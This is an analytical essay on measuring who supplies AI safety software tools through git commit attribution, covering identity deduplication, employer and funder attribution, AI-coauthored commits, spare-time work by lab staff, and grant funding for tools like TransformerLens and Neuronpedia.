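Git, the program that records commits, takes the author's name and email address from the settings of the computer in use. A developer who commits from both a laptop and a server may therefore appear as two people. In *ALFAA*, Amreen, Mockus and colleagues (2019) call these duplicate identities synonyms. The opposite error is a homonym, where several people share one identity. The names "unknown", "root" and "nobody" were among the most common in their collection of over a billion commits.

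Synonyms (multiple identities for the same person) can change a supplier's measured share. If an engineer at a frontier lab makes 50 commits from a work address and 50 from a Gmail address, a script that treats the two addresses as different people will credit the lab with half of the engineer's commits and put the other half under "unknown".

A simple way to remove duplicate contributors is to merge identities that share a name or an email address. Osborne and colleagues did this for PyTorch and reduced 3,434 apparent contributors to 3,058. Three reviewers found six errors in the result. But the rule would also merge everyone who committed as "root".

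Amreen and colleagues built a more careful method and tried it on OpenStack, a large collection of cloud computing software with 16,007 author identities. They compared every identity with every other, which gave about 256 million pairs. For each pair, they measured how similar the names and addresses were, giving less weight to common names. They also compared the files changed under each identity, the time zones of those changes, and the wording of the change descriptions. They labelled 2,345 difficult pairs by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to classify the rest.

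In tests on labelled pairs that the classifier hadn't seen, 99.9% of its matches were correct and it found 99.7% of the true matches. The labels were fairly reliable, since two people who judged 1,060 pairs agreed on 98.3% of them. Amreen and colleagues also showed developers the commits that the method had assigned to them, and none of the 45 who gave valid answers disowned any. That is good evidence against wrong merges but not against missed ones, because the developers didn't see the commits that the method had failed to assign to them.

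An analysis of OpenStack by the firm Bitergia did much worse by this standard. From the same 10,344 identities, Bitergia counted 8,840 people and Amreen and colleagues counted 6,271. The comparison assumes that Amreen and colleagues' method is right, but the gap is large enough to make any count of contributors suspect unless someone has checked the merging of identities.

AI safety tools have far fewer contributors than OpenStack, so the simple rule is probably good enough for them, as long as someone checks the merged names and separates different people who share a name.

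### Finding employers

The quickest way to identify a contributor's employer is to read the domain of their email address. Osborne and colleagues call this the most accurate source, but it identified an affiliation for only 48.9% of contributors to TensorFlow, 37.0% to PyTorch and 9.2% to Transformers. For the rest, they used GitHub profiles and web searches. Looking up one contributor could take ten minutes, and the labelling took three researchers a working week.

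A review of 300 commits found five inconsistent labels. The automated labels matched the hand-checked ones for 92.0% of TensorFlow's commits and 83.9% of PyTorch's, but only 39.5% of Transformers'. Many safety tools are probably more like Transformers, because small teams and volunteers often use personal email addresses. A script that works well on Google's TensorFlow could therefore fail on most of these tools.

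Spinellis, Kotti and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset of Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software*, used email domains to identify 17,264 projects that seemed to be mainly the work of paid employees. They checked a sample of 378 by hand and judged that 89% fit that description. They didn't measure how accurately their method matched people to employers, or how many such projects it missed. The two people who labelled the sample agreed 78% of the time, but their agreement was weak after correcting for chance, so the category seems hard to apply.

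Even in these projects, authors with an email address at the main company made only 45% of the commits. The other commits could come from outsiders or from employees using personal addresses, and the email domain isn't enough to tell which. A company address also doesn't show that someone was working for the company when they made the commit.

Both studies sorted contributors in ways that don't suit AI safety. Spinellis and colleagues removed university domains and kept only projects with above-average numbers of commits and stars. Osborne and colleagues recorded anyone who didn't work for a company as a "volunteer". Applied literally, that rule would count a hobbyist, a professor and a salaried engineer at the UK AI Security Institute all as volunteers. Measuring what governments, universities and nonprofits supply requires labelling these people separately from the start.

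Osborne and colleagues also left out anyone with fewer than five commits, which saved a lot of labelling. Their percentages imply that about 280 of the 1,392 contributors to Transformers remained. The other 1,100 or so made at least one commit each, so the cut-off removed at least a tenth of the project's commits. If people who send one small fix are mostly volunteers, the cut-off makes volunteers look less important than they are.

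### A public correction list

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes and other software for running online services. It keeps a public list of developers' email addresses and employers, and uses it to produce statistics on which companies contribute to its projects. Developers and companies can submit corrections to the list for review. CNCF imports new affiliations into its statistics about every four weeks.

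The list has three labels for people without a known employer. "Independent" means the developer works alone, "Not Found" means somebody searched for an employer without success, and "Unknown" means nobody has assigned one yet. Combining the last two would hide whether more searching might help. CNCF also calculates its figures in different ways, such as grouping unidentified people by email provider or putting them all under "Unknown". It says that "our mapping is never complete" and keeps a separate file of doubtful cases.

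People who have changed employers need dated entries. CNCF asks for old email addresses as well as current ones, because earlier commits still contain the old ones. *Change Affiliation*, CNCF's instructions for maintainers who change jobs, starts with an update to the same list.

GitHub profiles usually give only the current employer, so relying on them causes the same error as crediting a paper to its authors' current employers. Osborne and colleagues tried to record affiliations at the time of each commit, but if someone used both a private and a company email address, they credited all of that person's commits to the company. This rule would wrongly credit the company with private commits made before the person was hired.

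A shared list like CNCF's would suit AI safety, where a few hundred people probably write most of the common tools. Contributors could correct mistakes that an outsider couldn't spot. The corrections might be uneven, though, because a company that cares about its ranking has a reason to check its entries, while a volunteer may never hear of the list. CNCF also lets people ask for their addresses to be removed. Anyone estimating affiliations should do the same and count those people's commits as "unknown".

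### The unit decides the answer

Osborne and colleagues summarise their results as roughly 80% of commits from the host company and 20% from outside companies. Their detailed figures are more complicated because the company shares exclude volunteers and people with unknown affiliations.

| | Host's share of company commits | Host's share of company net lines | Volunteers' share of commits | Unknown share of commits |
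|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (Meta) | 84% | 84% | 5% | 2% |
| TensorFlow (Google) | 85% | 34% | 10% | 4% |
| Transformers (Hugging Face) | 91% | 94% | 10% | 1% |

If the last two columns are shares of all the commits counted, adding volunteers and unknown contributors back to the totals gives Meta 78%, Google 73% and Hugging Face 81%. Outside companies then have 15%, 13% and 8%, respectively. The 80% figure is therefore a fair summary, but the other 20% includes volunteers and unknown contributors.

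Google's measured share of TensorFlow depends heavily on the unit. Google made 85% of the company commits and employed 48% of the developers the study counted, but it contributed only 34% of the net lines (lines added minus lines deleted). Nvidia contributed 15% of the net lines, Intel 12% and IBM 9%.

From these figures, the average commit by another company added about 11 times as many net lines as the average commit by Google. Chip makers may have added large blocks of code for their own hardware while Google's engineers made many small repairs, but the study doesn't test this explanation. Net lines are an especially poor measure of repairs, because an engineer who spends a month replacing 5,000 lines with 2,000 better ones scores minus 3,000.

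Commit counts also depend on developers' habits. One developer may record every small step, while another saves a week's work in one commit. Some projects combine all the commits in an outsider's proposal into one before accepting it. If a lab's own engineers skip that step, the lab's share of commits will be too high.

Neither commits nor lines are good enough to use alone, so it would be sensible to use commits for the main estimate and report lines next to them. Where the two disagree as much as they do for TensorFlow, someone should read the largest commits to find out why. If a safety tool with a weight of 0.05 had the same pattern as TensorFlow, switching between commits and lines would move the host's total by about 2.5 percentage points.

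Errors in individual affiliations matter most in small projects. Half of the commits to TensorFlow came from 78 people, half of those to PyTorch came from 43, and half of those to Transformers came from only five. If a safety tool has one main developer, the whole estimate may depend on where that person worked. Spending an hour on each of the top five contributors is therefore better than spending ten minutes on each of the next thirty.

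Even a correct affiliation may not show who paid for the work. Quansight, a software consultancy, made 5% of all company commits to PyTorch, more than any company except Meta, but Meta paid it to do this work. One developer told Osborne and colleagues that an observer would assume the two companies' staff "were all one big team". Attributing these commits to Quansight is right if the question is who employed the programmers. Under the payer rule, they should go to Meta, whose share of company commits would rise to 89%.

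### When the author's name is wrong

Git doesn't check that the name and email address on a commit belong to the person who made it. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich et al., 2025) studied how this affects about 50,000 widely used projects on GitHub. It distinguishes between the author, who writes the change; the committer, who adds it to the project's history; and the pusher, who uploads it. GitHub makes the pusher log in, but it uses the unchecked author field to link the commit to a profile. Someone could therefore make a project appear to have contributions from a respected developer who had never seen it.

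A falsely attributed commit would be hard to notice. In 85.9% of the projects, at least one commit already listed different people as author and committer, often for innocent reasons, such as a maintainer adding a change that somebody else wrote. These projects are exposed to false attribution, but the figure doesn't mean that anyone has exploited them.

About 3 million of the 26 million commits weren't linked to any GitHub account. Someone else could claim some of them and appear to have done the work. Identifying contributors by profile links would therefore miss these commits or, worse, credit them to whoever claimed them. Using the name and email address recorded in the commit is safer, since a later claim doesn't change them.

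Developers can sign commits with a private cryptographic key so that others can check who made them, but few do. Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and that only 5% of commits were signed. Excluding unsigned commits would therefore leave very few to count. A signature also comes from the committer, so it doesn't prove who wrote the change or where they worked.

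Like fake dependencies, forged commits are unlikely to distort an estimate for safety tools as long as no funder bases payments on the score. Honest mistakes, such as outdated email addresses and contributors listed under more than one name, probably cause much more error.

### Work that leaves no commit

A maintainer who finds a flaw in a proposed change and explains how to fix it may not make any commits. People who answer users' questions, plan a tool's design or pay for its servers may not make any either. Documentation leaves commits only if it is in the repository, and the computing behind Gemma Scope or the National Deep Inference Fabric leaves almost none.

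Young and colleagues, from the University of Vermont and Google, tried to find out how many contributors don't appear in commit counts. They studied 2,855 projects that use All Contributors, a system for listing who helped a project and what each person did. It has 32 categories of contribution, including review, design, ideas, translation and finding funding.

In 29.5% of the projects, this list included more people than GitHub's contributor panel, which shows the people with the most commits, up to 100. In 8.1%, it included more people than a fuller record of GitHub activity, which includes reviews and comments on reported problems. An estimator can therefore recover many of the missing people by collecting this activity as well as commits.

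In most of the projects, everyone on the contributor list had written code. The lists also left out many people who had written code, perhaps because maintainers add names by hand or want to recognise only substantial help.

These results count people, so they can't show how much work commit records miss. Someone with two commits and 500 reviews appears in both records, so the comparison shows no gap, even though a commit count would miss nearly all of that person's work. Young and colleagues also studied only projects that had chosen to use the system, and those projects may be unusually generous with credit. Over half were written mainly in JavaScript or the related language TypeScript, and only 189 mainly in Python, the usual language for AI safety tools.

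Much of the work missing from GitHub's records was code. Some projects develop their software elsewhere and copy it to GitHub, which hides who wrote it. Frontier labs may do something similar when they build a tool in private and publish it all at once. For example, a lab might spend a year on a library and release it as one commit of 40,000 lines, and volunteers might then make 199 commits that add 10,000 lines. The lab would get 0.5% of the credit counting commits and 80% counting lines.

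Lines are clearly the better unit here, although they were misleading for repairs. Anyone estimating contributions should check the first commit of every tool. If it contains a nearly finished program, only the developers can say how long it took and who worked on it, although release posts and papers may at least give names.

### Code written by AI models

Many programmers now use coding agents, AI systems that can edit files, run tests and make commits. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to each commit naming Claude as a co-author, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The line normally includes an Anthropic email address. A script that matches email domains to employers could therefore list Anthropic as a contributor to thousands of projects that its staff have never worked on.

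Crediting Anthropic for contributions made with Claude would be a mistake in an estimate of supply. If a volunteer uses Claude to fix a fault in a hypothetical library, ProbeKit, the volunteer chooses the task and decides to submit the result. The volunteer or their employer probably pays for the model. Anthropic sells a general-purpose product and may not know that ProbeKit exists. Similarly, a laptop maker doesn't supply safety tools just because researchers write them on its laptops.

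The comparison gets weaker as agents do more of the work. Quansight's programmers got credit for the code that Meta paid them to write, so someone could argue that a lab should get credit when its model writes nearly all of a tool. But Quansight assigned its own staff to PyTorch, while a lab that sells access to a model doesn't choose which projects benefit. If the lab gave free access to the developers of a safety tool, that would be a subsidy, and an estimator could record its value separately, like the research credits that some authors acknowledge. If a lab's own employees use the model to build a shared tool, the lab already gets credit through them.

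The best rule is to credit the person who submitted the commit, use that person's affiliation, and note any model's involvement in a separate column. Bot filters need adjusting so that they keep human commits that list a model as co-author. If an agent is the only listed author, the estimator should look for the person who gave it the task or approved the change.

This rule determines who gets credit, but not how much. A programmer with an agent can produce in an afternoon what used to take a week. Suppose a university's researchers make 400 commits by hand in 400 hours, and a nonprofit later uses an agent to make 400 commits in 100 hours. Each gets 50% of the credit by commits, but the university put in 80% of the hours. Counting lines wouldn't help, because agents can also write long programs quickly. The distortion favours recent work over old work, and suppliers that can afford a lot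 of model use over those that can't. Hours or money would better measure what each supplier gave up, though an equal split may be fair if the aim is to measure how much working code each one provided.

#### How common these commits are

No published study appears to give the share of public commits that coding agents helped write, either overall or for AI safety tools. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of projects on GitHub showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. Agents had co-authored only a handful of commits in some of these projects and most commits in others. The share of commits could therefore be much lower than the share of projects.

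Commit counts vary widely between studies. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* collected 7.8 million commits co-authored by Claude over 13 months, from more than 185,000 people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found 886,122 commits from Claude Code, about a ninth as many. The two studies probably searched different collections of commits. The census describes its totals as a lower bound because some agents leave no visible trace.

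The highest share comes from an unusual group of projects, add-ons for Claude Code. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) found that agents had co-authored 35.5% of the commits in these projects. Nearly all of those commits involved Claude, as expected from people who build for it. The share also varied by task, from 40.1% of commits that improved speed to 16.2% of those that undid earlier changes. These figures can't show whether safety researchers use agents as heavily.

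All of these studies rely on marks that agents or their users leave. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), for example, searched the author and co-author fields for names such as Claude, Cursor and Copilot. Claude Code adds its name by default, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes, but other tools may not, and people can copy code from a chatbot without mentioning it. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, classified 95.2% of 14,300 commits as involving AI, but only 29.5% of the 14,300 explicitly disclosed its use. The 95.2% figure is probably too high to apply to GitHub in general, but the difference suggests that many developers don't disclose their use of AI.

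Agents also differ in how often their marks appear in commits. In the census, OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) but hardly appeared in commits, while Claude Code was the largest by commits but hardly appeared in pull requests. Giving less credit for commits that name an agent, on the grounds that they took less effort, would therefore penalise people who use Claude Code and leave most Codex users unaffected, even if both groups had done the same amount of work. Until there is a fairer way to detect agents, it is better to count marked and unmarked commits equally and report how many of each supplier's commits carry a mark.

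## Lab employees who contribute in a personal capacity

An engineer at a frontier lab may write code in their own time without telling anyone at work, so knowing where a programmer worked on the date of a commit isn't enough to determine who supplied the code.

*How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which employers support open-source work. In "purposeful" sponsorship, a company assigns its staff to a project. In "de facto" sponsorship, people contribute during working hours although nobody told them to, sometimes without their managers' knowledge. In early surveys, 38% to 55% of open-source developers contributed during work time, but the surveys didn't separate these two situations. Unassigned work that people do in their own time fits neither category, because the employer doesn't pay for the hours, and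 it is the clearest case of contributing in a personal capacity.

### What the labs gave TransformerLens

After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, Neel Nanda tried to do research on his own. In *Transformer Lens*, an early introduction to the TransformerLens library, he explains that he wrote the library because he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He also credits Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garcon, the tool he modeled the library on, and with showing him the value of good infrastructure. When Filan interviewed him for a podcast in early 2023, Nanda was still an independent researcher but was about to join DeepMind. He later took over DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team when the previous lead stepped down.

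Nanda learned about interpretability tools while Anthropic paid him, and he had Garcon's design to follow. But Anthropic wasn't paying him when he wrote TransformerLens, which he needed to write partly because researchers outside Anthropic couldn't use Garcon. Crediting Anthropic for his experience would also mean crediting Cambridge, where he studied, and the previous employers of everyone else who worked on the library. It seems better to record Garcon as the source of the design and give Anthropic no attribution share for the code.

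Google DeepMind does not appear to have contributed to the first version, from 2022. It has paid Nanda's salary since he joined, and he may have worked on the library or advised its maintainers during that time. To find out, an estimator would have to look for commits he made after joining and ask him whether they were part of his job.

Other people took over the maintenance. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, an undated announcement, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer who became the part-time primary maintainer in April at Joseph Bloom's suggestion. The year must be 2024 or later, because he mentions support for Meta's Llama 3, and other copies of the project's pages point to 2024. In his first month, the project merged about 30 proposed changes from around 20 people. Jonah Larson, a former colleague of Meyer's, began contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February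 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson gives Meyer much of the credit for the design of version 3.0. Neither maintainer's announcement names an employer or funder for the work, so the payer should be recorded as "unknown" unless a grant record identifies one.

Anyone who credited the library to its first author's current employer would attribute all of this to Google DeepMind. The same shortcut would credit SAELens to the British government, because Bloom is now the model transparency lead at UK AISI. According to Manifund, which passes donors' money to projects, he was an independent researcher when he received a grant in 2023 and used it to release SAELens. The institute may have paid for his work on SAELens since he joined, but it didn't pay for the first release.

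### One library, three answers

Suppose a library has 100 commits of equal size. One programmer made 30 of them as an unpaid volunteer, then joined a frontier lab and made another 20 in the evenings. A maintainer living on a grant from a nonprofit made the remaining 50. The lab's share depends on the convention for assigning commits to employers:

| Convention | Frontier lab | Volunteers | Nonprofits |
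|---|---|---|---|
| Current employer | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Employer on the date of each commit | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Only work that the employer assigned | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first convention is wrong for measuring supply, because the programmer finished 30 of the commits before joining the lab. A dated list of affiliations produces the second. The third fits the idea of personal capacity best, but it requires information that code repositories don't record.

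The last two conventions are the ends of a scale. Let A be the number of commits that the lab assigned, P the number that its employees made in their own time, and T the total. If λ is the fraction of credit that an employer gets for work it merely permits, the lab's attribution share is

$$a(i,\text{lab}) = \frac{A + \lambda P}{T}$$

In the example, A is 0 and P is 20, so the lab gets 20% when λ is 1 and nothing when λ is 0. If the library has a tool weight of 0.05, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds one percentage point to the lab's total. Using the current employer instead would add another 1.5 points.

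An estimator who doesn't know whether the lab assigned the 20 commits should report a range of 0% to 20% for the lab's share. Email addresses can't resolve this uncertainty, because a programmer may use the same Gmail address for assigned and personal work.

### How existing counts treat unpaid work

Jonathan Corbet publishes statistics on who employs Linux kernel developers, with two categories for people without a listed employer. In a comment on LWN's *2.6.39 development statistics* (2011), he explained that "None" covers people known to work on their own time, usually because they have said so, and "Unknown" covers people about whom the compilers of the statistics have no information. BetaNews' *Both basement nerds and major corporations contribute to the Linux kernel* (2013) quotes a similar definition of "None", which adds that no company contributes financially to the work. The kernel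 developer Greg Kroah-Hartman told Datamation that "Unknown" also includes a few people who don't want to name their employer.

Keeping these categories separate shows how uncertain the unpaid share is. Datamation reported that developers with no corporate affiliation made 16.2% of kernel changes after version 2.6.36, and those with an unknown affiliation made 4.3%. For version 6.19, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) gives 3.9% for "None" and 9.8% for "Unknown". The unpaid share has probably fallen, but some of the apparent fall could come from unpaid developers not yet classified. If the other labels are right, the unpaid share for 6.19 is between 3.9% and 13.7%. The "None" share also varies between releases, and LWN put it at 6.5% for version 6.16, three releases earlier.

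Linux kernel development reports classify developers partly by their own answers. *Linux kernel development reports for the 5.10 release*, an email on the LTP mailing list, offers a category for hobbyists and unaffiliated people who do kernel work but are "not getting paid by any corporation to do it". The category depends on whether someone is paid for the kernel work, so an employed lab engineer who works on the kernel as a hobby could choose it. Consultants and academics have their own categories. Developers can also ask to remain "Unknown" or to have their answers kept private.

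The kernel's records, like CNCF's list, can include the dates of job changes. In a thread on the Linux kernel mailing list, *Who wrote 2.6.28* (2009), Corbet said that his software could handle developers who changed employers but kept their email address, if someone kept the database current. Dates wouldn't help with the invented programmer's last 20 commits, because the programmer has the same employer in the afternoon and the evening.

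Stackalytics was a website that credited contributions to OpenStack to companies. In Launchpad's *Some personal contributions are wrongly divided to companies*, a user complained that the site had, for example, credited Nebula with commits that a developer made before joining the company in August 2012. The user also found employees of OpenStack's member companies listed as independent, and asked whether they might be volunteering regardless of what their companies had decided. The Nebula credit was an error if the user had the dates right, but the independent listings may have been correct. The question expired without an answer, so it is unclear whether anyone at Stackalytics agreed with either complaint.

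### Guessing from the time of day

Asking people takes time, so some researchers have tried to identify paid work from the hour of each commit. *Paid vs. Volunteer Work in Open Source*, by Riehle, Riemer and colleagues, covers the Linux kernel from 2005 to 2011 and more than 5,000 other active projects from 2000 to 2007. It counts commits made between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays as paid work and the rest as volunteer work. Depending on the data, 45% to 55% of commits fell within those hours. Riehle (2018) reported a similar split on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, with 2.6 million commits inside working hours and 3.0 million outside.

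Developers clearly prefer to work during weekday office hours, which make up only 24% of the week. That doesn't mean someone else is paying for the work, because students, freelancers and unemployed people can also write code on a Tuesday morning. Riehle and colleagues count students as paying for their own work, because time spent on open source delays their graduation. Under that definition, "paid" work needn't have an outside payer, so it is a poor guide to which organisation supplied a tool. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of five company-initiated projects in which both paid developers and volunteers made most of their contributions between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

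#### A test at Mozilla

Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automatically Identifying Paid Open Source Developers*, tested the office-hours rule on software from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They looked up the employment histories of 391 developers with more than 100 commits each and found that Mozilla had hired 261 of them. The rule identified only 41% of the commits they classified as paid. Of the commits made in office hours, 74% were paid, compared with 78% of all commits, so the rule did worse than random guessing.

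Part of the reason is that Mozilla's employees often worked outside office hours. But a second study, *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018), found that hired Firefox developers worked more in office hours than volunteers did. The results may differ because a few very active employees who work at all hours can dominate a count of commits but have little effect on a comparison of people.

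The Mozilla test also has a weakness for measuring personal-capacity work, because it classified commits by whether Mozilla employed the developer, not by whether Mozilla had assigned the work. If an employee fixed a fault on Saturday for fun, the test would count the office-hours rule as wrong for calling it volunteer work, even though the rule was arguably right. The 41% figure shows that the rule is bad at finding employees' commits, but not how many of those commits were part of their jobs.

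Claes and colleagues tried to improve on the rule with models that used several features of a developer's activity, including weekend work and the time between commits. The best model scored 0.72 on the commits of less active developers, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. They concluded that automatic methods still weren't as good as looking people up.

#### Machine-learning libraries

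Liu, Zhang and Zou (2024), in *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries*, studied software closer to AI safety tools. They sorted 7,640 contributors to six libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, by their most common commit time, number of commits, size of commits and number of programming languages used. They defined working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. local time.

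| | Working hours | After hours |
|---|---|---|
| Core contributors | 1,249 | 1,170 |
| Peripheral contributors | 2,765 | 2,456 |

Liu and colleagues found that nearly half of the core contributors usually worked after hours, but these contributors should not all be counted as volunteers. In the commit study by Osborne and colleagues, volunteers made at most about a tenth of the commits to either PyTorch or TensorFlow. The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues counted people across six libraries rather than commits to two. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that employers pay many after-hours contributors for the work.

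The profiles describe habits and weren't designed to identify who is paid. The typical peripheral contributor made one commit, so the time of that commit may determine whether they count as working after hours. Riehle and colleagues' method has a similar problem. It classifies developers as "paid" if they made at least 95% of their commits in working hours, so anyone with one commit is classified as "paid" or "volunteer" based on that commit alone.

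#### Flexible hours and time zones

In a study of night and weekend work, Claes and colleagues found that two thirds of the most active developers kept roughly office hours, typically from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. The rest worked mostly from noon to midnight, including at weekends. The busiest eight-hour period contained between 31% and 91% of commits, depending on the project. A working-hours rule that suits one project could therefore fail badly on another, and frontier labs and grant-funded researchers may have less regular hours than the companies in these studies.

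Time zones cause further errors. For projects other than Linux, Riehle and colleagues used a database that recorded commits in UTC, without the developer's time zone. They identified the locations of 580 developers out of 45,870. For the others, they chose whichever time zone made the developer's weekly pattern of commits most like that of the known group. But a hobbyist in Berlin who codes from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. produces the same timestamps as someone in New York who codes from noon to 4 p.m. The method could easily place the hobbyist in New York and count the work as paid. The share of working-hours commits was higher in the group that included guessed time zones (55.4%) than in the other group (47.3%), though the groups also differed in other ways.

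Git records the time of each commit in the time zone set on the computer where it is made. Researchers who study large models often work on remote servers, which may be set to UTC. A commit made at noon in San Francisco in summer would then appear as 7 p.m., and a lab employee's assigned work would look like something done in their free time.

For AI safety tools, commit times are useful mainly for deciding which contributors to ask whether the work was part of their job. A lab employee who makes nearly all of their commits at weekends is worth asking, but that pattern alone isn't strong enough evidence to change who gets the credit.

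### What employment terms add

Employment terms help determine who owns spare-time code, which is a separate question from who supplied it. In the United States, an employer generally owns the copyright in code that an employee writes as part of the job. Many technology companies also use contracts to claim related work that employees do in their spare time.

Section 2870 of California's Labor Code limits these claims. A contract can't require employees to hand over an invention that they developed entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The exceptions are inventions that relate to the employer's business or to its actual or "demonstrably anticipated" research, or that result from the employee's work for the employer. The statute would probably protect a lab engineer who writes a recipe app at home, but it might not protect one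 who writes an interpretability library, because frontier labs do interpretability research. It is also unlikely to help staff in London, where Google DeepMind is based.

In its public guidance on open source, Google warns employees that its business is so broad that it probably owns their personal projects. They can ask an internal committee to release the company's claim, or they can publish the code with Google as the copyright holder. The second route can put Google's name on code that no manager asked for, so a Google copyright notice is good evidence of who owns the code but only weak evidence that the company assigned the work.

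A missing notice isn't conclusive either. The company may have given up its claim, the employee may never have asked it to, or the work may have been part of the job and the notice left out by mistake. An employee who skipped the approval procedure may also be reluctant to answer questions about it, which is a good reason to let employees answer privately, as the people who compile the kernel's figures do.

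### People with two employers

A contributor can also have a second job unrelated to the tool. In a funding request from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact listed the planned weekly hours of six people on the Inspect Evals team. A software engineer who would also be contracting with Anthropic was listed for 4 to 8 hours. A senior engineer at an Australian bank was listed for 15 to 20, and a student working towards an honours degree for 10 to 15.

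If an estimator looked these people up online and credited their hours to the other organisation in each case, Anthropic would get about 5% of the team's time, the bank 14% and the university 10%, using the midpoint of each range. The bank would look like a larger supplier of AI safety evaluations than Anthropic, though neither appears to have taken part in the project. Arcadia Impact managed the work and paid for much of it through a contract with UK AISI, so the hours belong to Arcadia under the employer rule and largely to the British government under the payer rule.

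The list also includes an engineer who joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became a paid contractor in January 2025. The engineer's early commits should count as volunteer work and the later ones as paid work. An affiliation record therefore needs to show both where the contributor worked at the time and which organisation each piece of work was for.

### Whether permission counts as supply

One can reasonably argue that an employer deserves some credit even when it only permits the work. A lab that could claim ownership of an employee's library gives something up when it lets the employee publish it. The lab could also discourage outside projects altogether, and a measure that ignores permission gives it no credit for choosing not to. A salary may also support spare-time work by letting someone spend their evenings on a library instead of a second job. If a nonprofit's grant counts as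 supply because it covers a programmer's living costs, it may seem unfair to ignore a salary that does the same.

The lab's salary differs from a grant because the nonprofit pays for work on the library, whereas the lab pays for other work and gets it. The programmer works on the library in their own evenings. Permission usually requires little of the employer, and counting it as supply would mean crediting nearly every employer that lets its staff have hobbies. Crediting only frontier labs for permission would be unfair to the bank in the Inspect Evals example.

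Permission may not increase the amount of work either. The hypothetical programmer made 30 commits before joining the lab and 20 afterwards. If the two periods were equally long, the job may have reduced what the programmer contributed. For a real tool, comparing commit rates before and after a job change would be useful evidence, though rates can also fall because people lose interest or finish what they set out to build.

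On balance, λ should be 0 in the main estimate for work that employees do in their own time. If a contributor confirms that they did unassigned work during paid hours, the estimator should credit it to the employer under the payer rule, because the employer paid for it, perhaps without knowing. The same goes for computing time that a lab provides for a hobby project. A second estimate with λ at 1 would show how much the labs' share depends on this choice.

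Assigned and spare-time work may also differ in how long they last. Zhang and colleagues found that being paid made developers on the Rust programming language more likely to become long-term contributors, contrary to what they had expected. They defined paid developers as people whom a company both pays and assigns to the project, but identified them mainly by company email addresses, so the group may include some who were contributing in their own time. If the result holds for AI safety tools, a library that a lab's employees maintain as a hobby may be more likely to lose its maintainers than one the lab pays them to maintain, even if both have the same number of commits this year.

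## Funding that arrives through intermediaries

Many people who maintain shared safety tools are paid through grants, often from intermediaries that collect money from donors and distribute it to projects. The payer rule could credit either the intermediary or its donors. Crediting the intermediary is easier because its name is on the grant, but doing so puts almost all of this funding under "nonprofits", including money that came from a frontier lab.

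The safest way to trace the money is to start with the tool, list each payment that reached it, then find out who funded each payer. Starting with the donors would mean following thousands of grants that have nothing to do with tools.

### TransformerLens

The maintainers' announcements don't identify who paid for TransformerLens, but grant records provide some of this information. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave Bryce Meyer $50,000 in August 2023. The payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describes the grant as a stipend for building open-source tools for mechanistic interpretability. The report doesn't mention TransformerLens, and Meyer became the library's primary maintainer at least eight months after the grant, so some of the money may have paid for work on other tools.

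A second payment came through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page, a ledger of the grant budget he controls there, lists $13,000 for "TransformerLens - Bridge Funding". Later, while version 3 was in beta, the project reported on Manifund that it had funding for full-time development until the end of the year, but didn't name the funder. A full-time engineer usually costs far more than $13,000 for even half a year, so the largest funder of version 3 may be missing from both records.

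It is also unclear who paid for the first version. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent research on interpretability. The grant may have covered his living costs while he wrote TransformerLens, but its description gives no date and doesn't mention the library. Counting the grant in full makes Open Philanthropy the direct source of 53% of the $133,000 in these three payments, while leaving it out reduces its direct share to zero. Only Nanda could say how much of the funded time went into the library.

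### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023 from two regrantors, people to whom Manifund gives a budget for making grants. That month, the same two also made the $25,000 grant behind Joseph Bloom's SAELens, which covered six months of work. According to Manifund, Neuronpedia later received money from LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Neuronpedia also lists Open Philanthropy and Anthropic among its supporters. Neither list includes amounts for these later funders.

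Counting only the amounts in these records would give Manifund's donors all the credit for Neuronpedia, even though their first grant was tiny and went to an early version of the site that was a game. The fairest entry for now is "unknown", with a note that at least two frontier labs have contributed. The OpenAI money isn't purely a lab's, because OpenAI set up the grants programme with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lin, who created Neuronpedia, could probably supply the missing amounts by email.

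The fundraising page *Decode*, which covers Neuronpedia and SAELens, lists another intermediary, Ashgro Inc, as the host. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations and handles the accounts for many projects that lack their own legal status. Zhang and colleagues' payout report lists Ashgro as the recipient of $272,800 for Apart Research, which runs research sprints, and $100,000 for Timaeus, a research group. A script that added up grants by recipient would merge these with any money for Neuronpedia.

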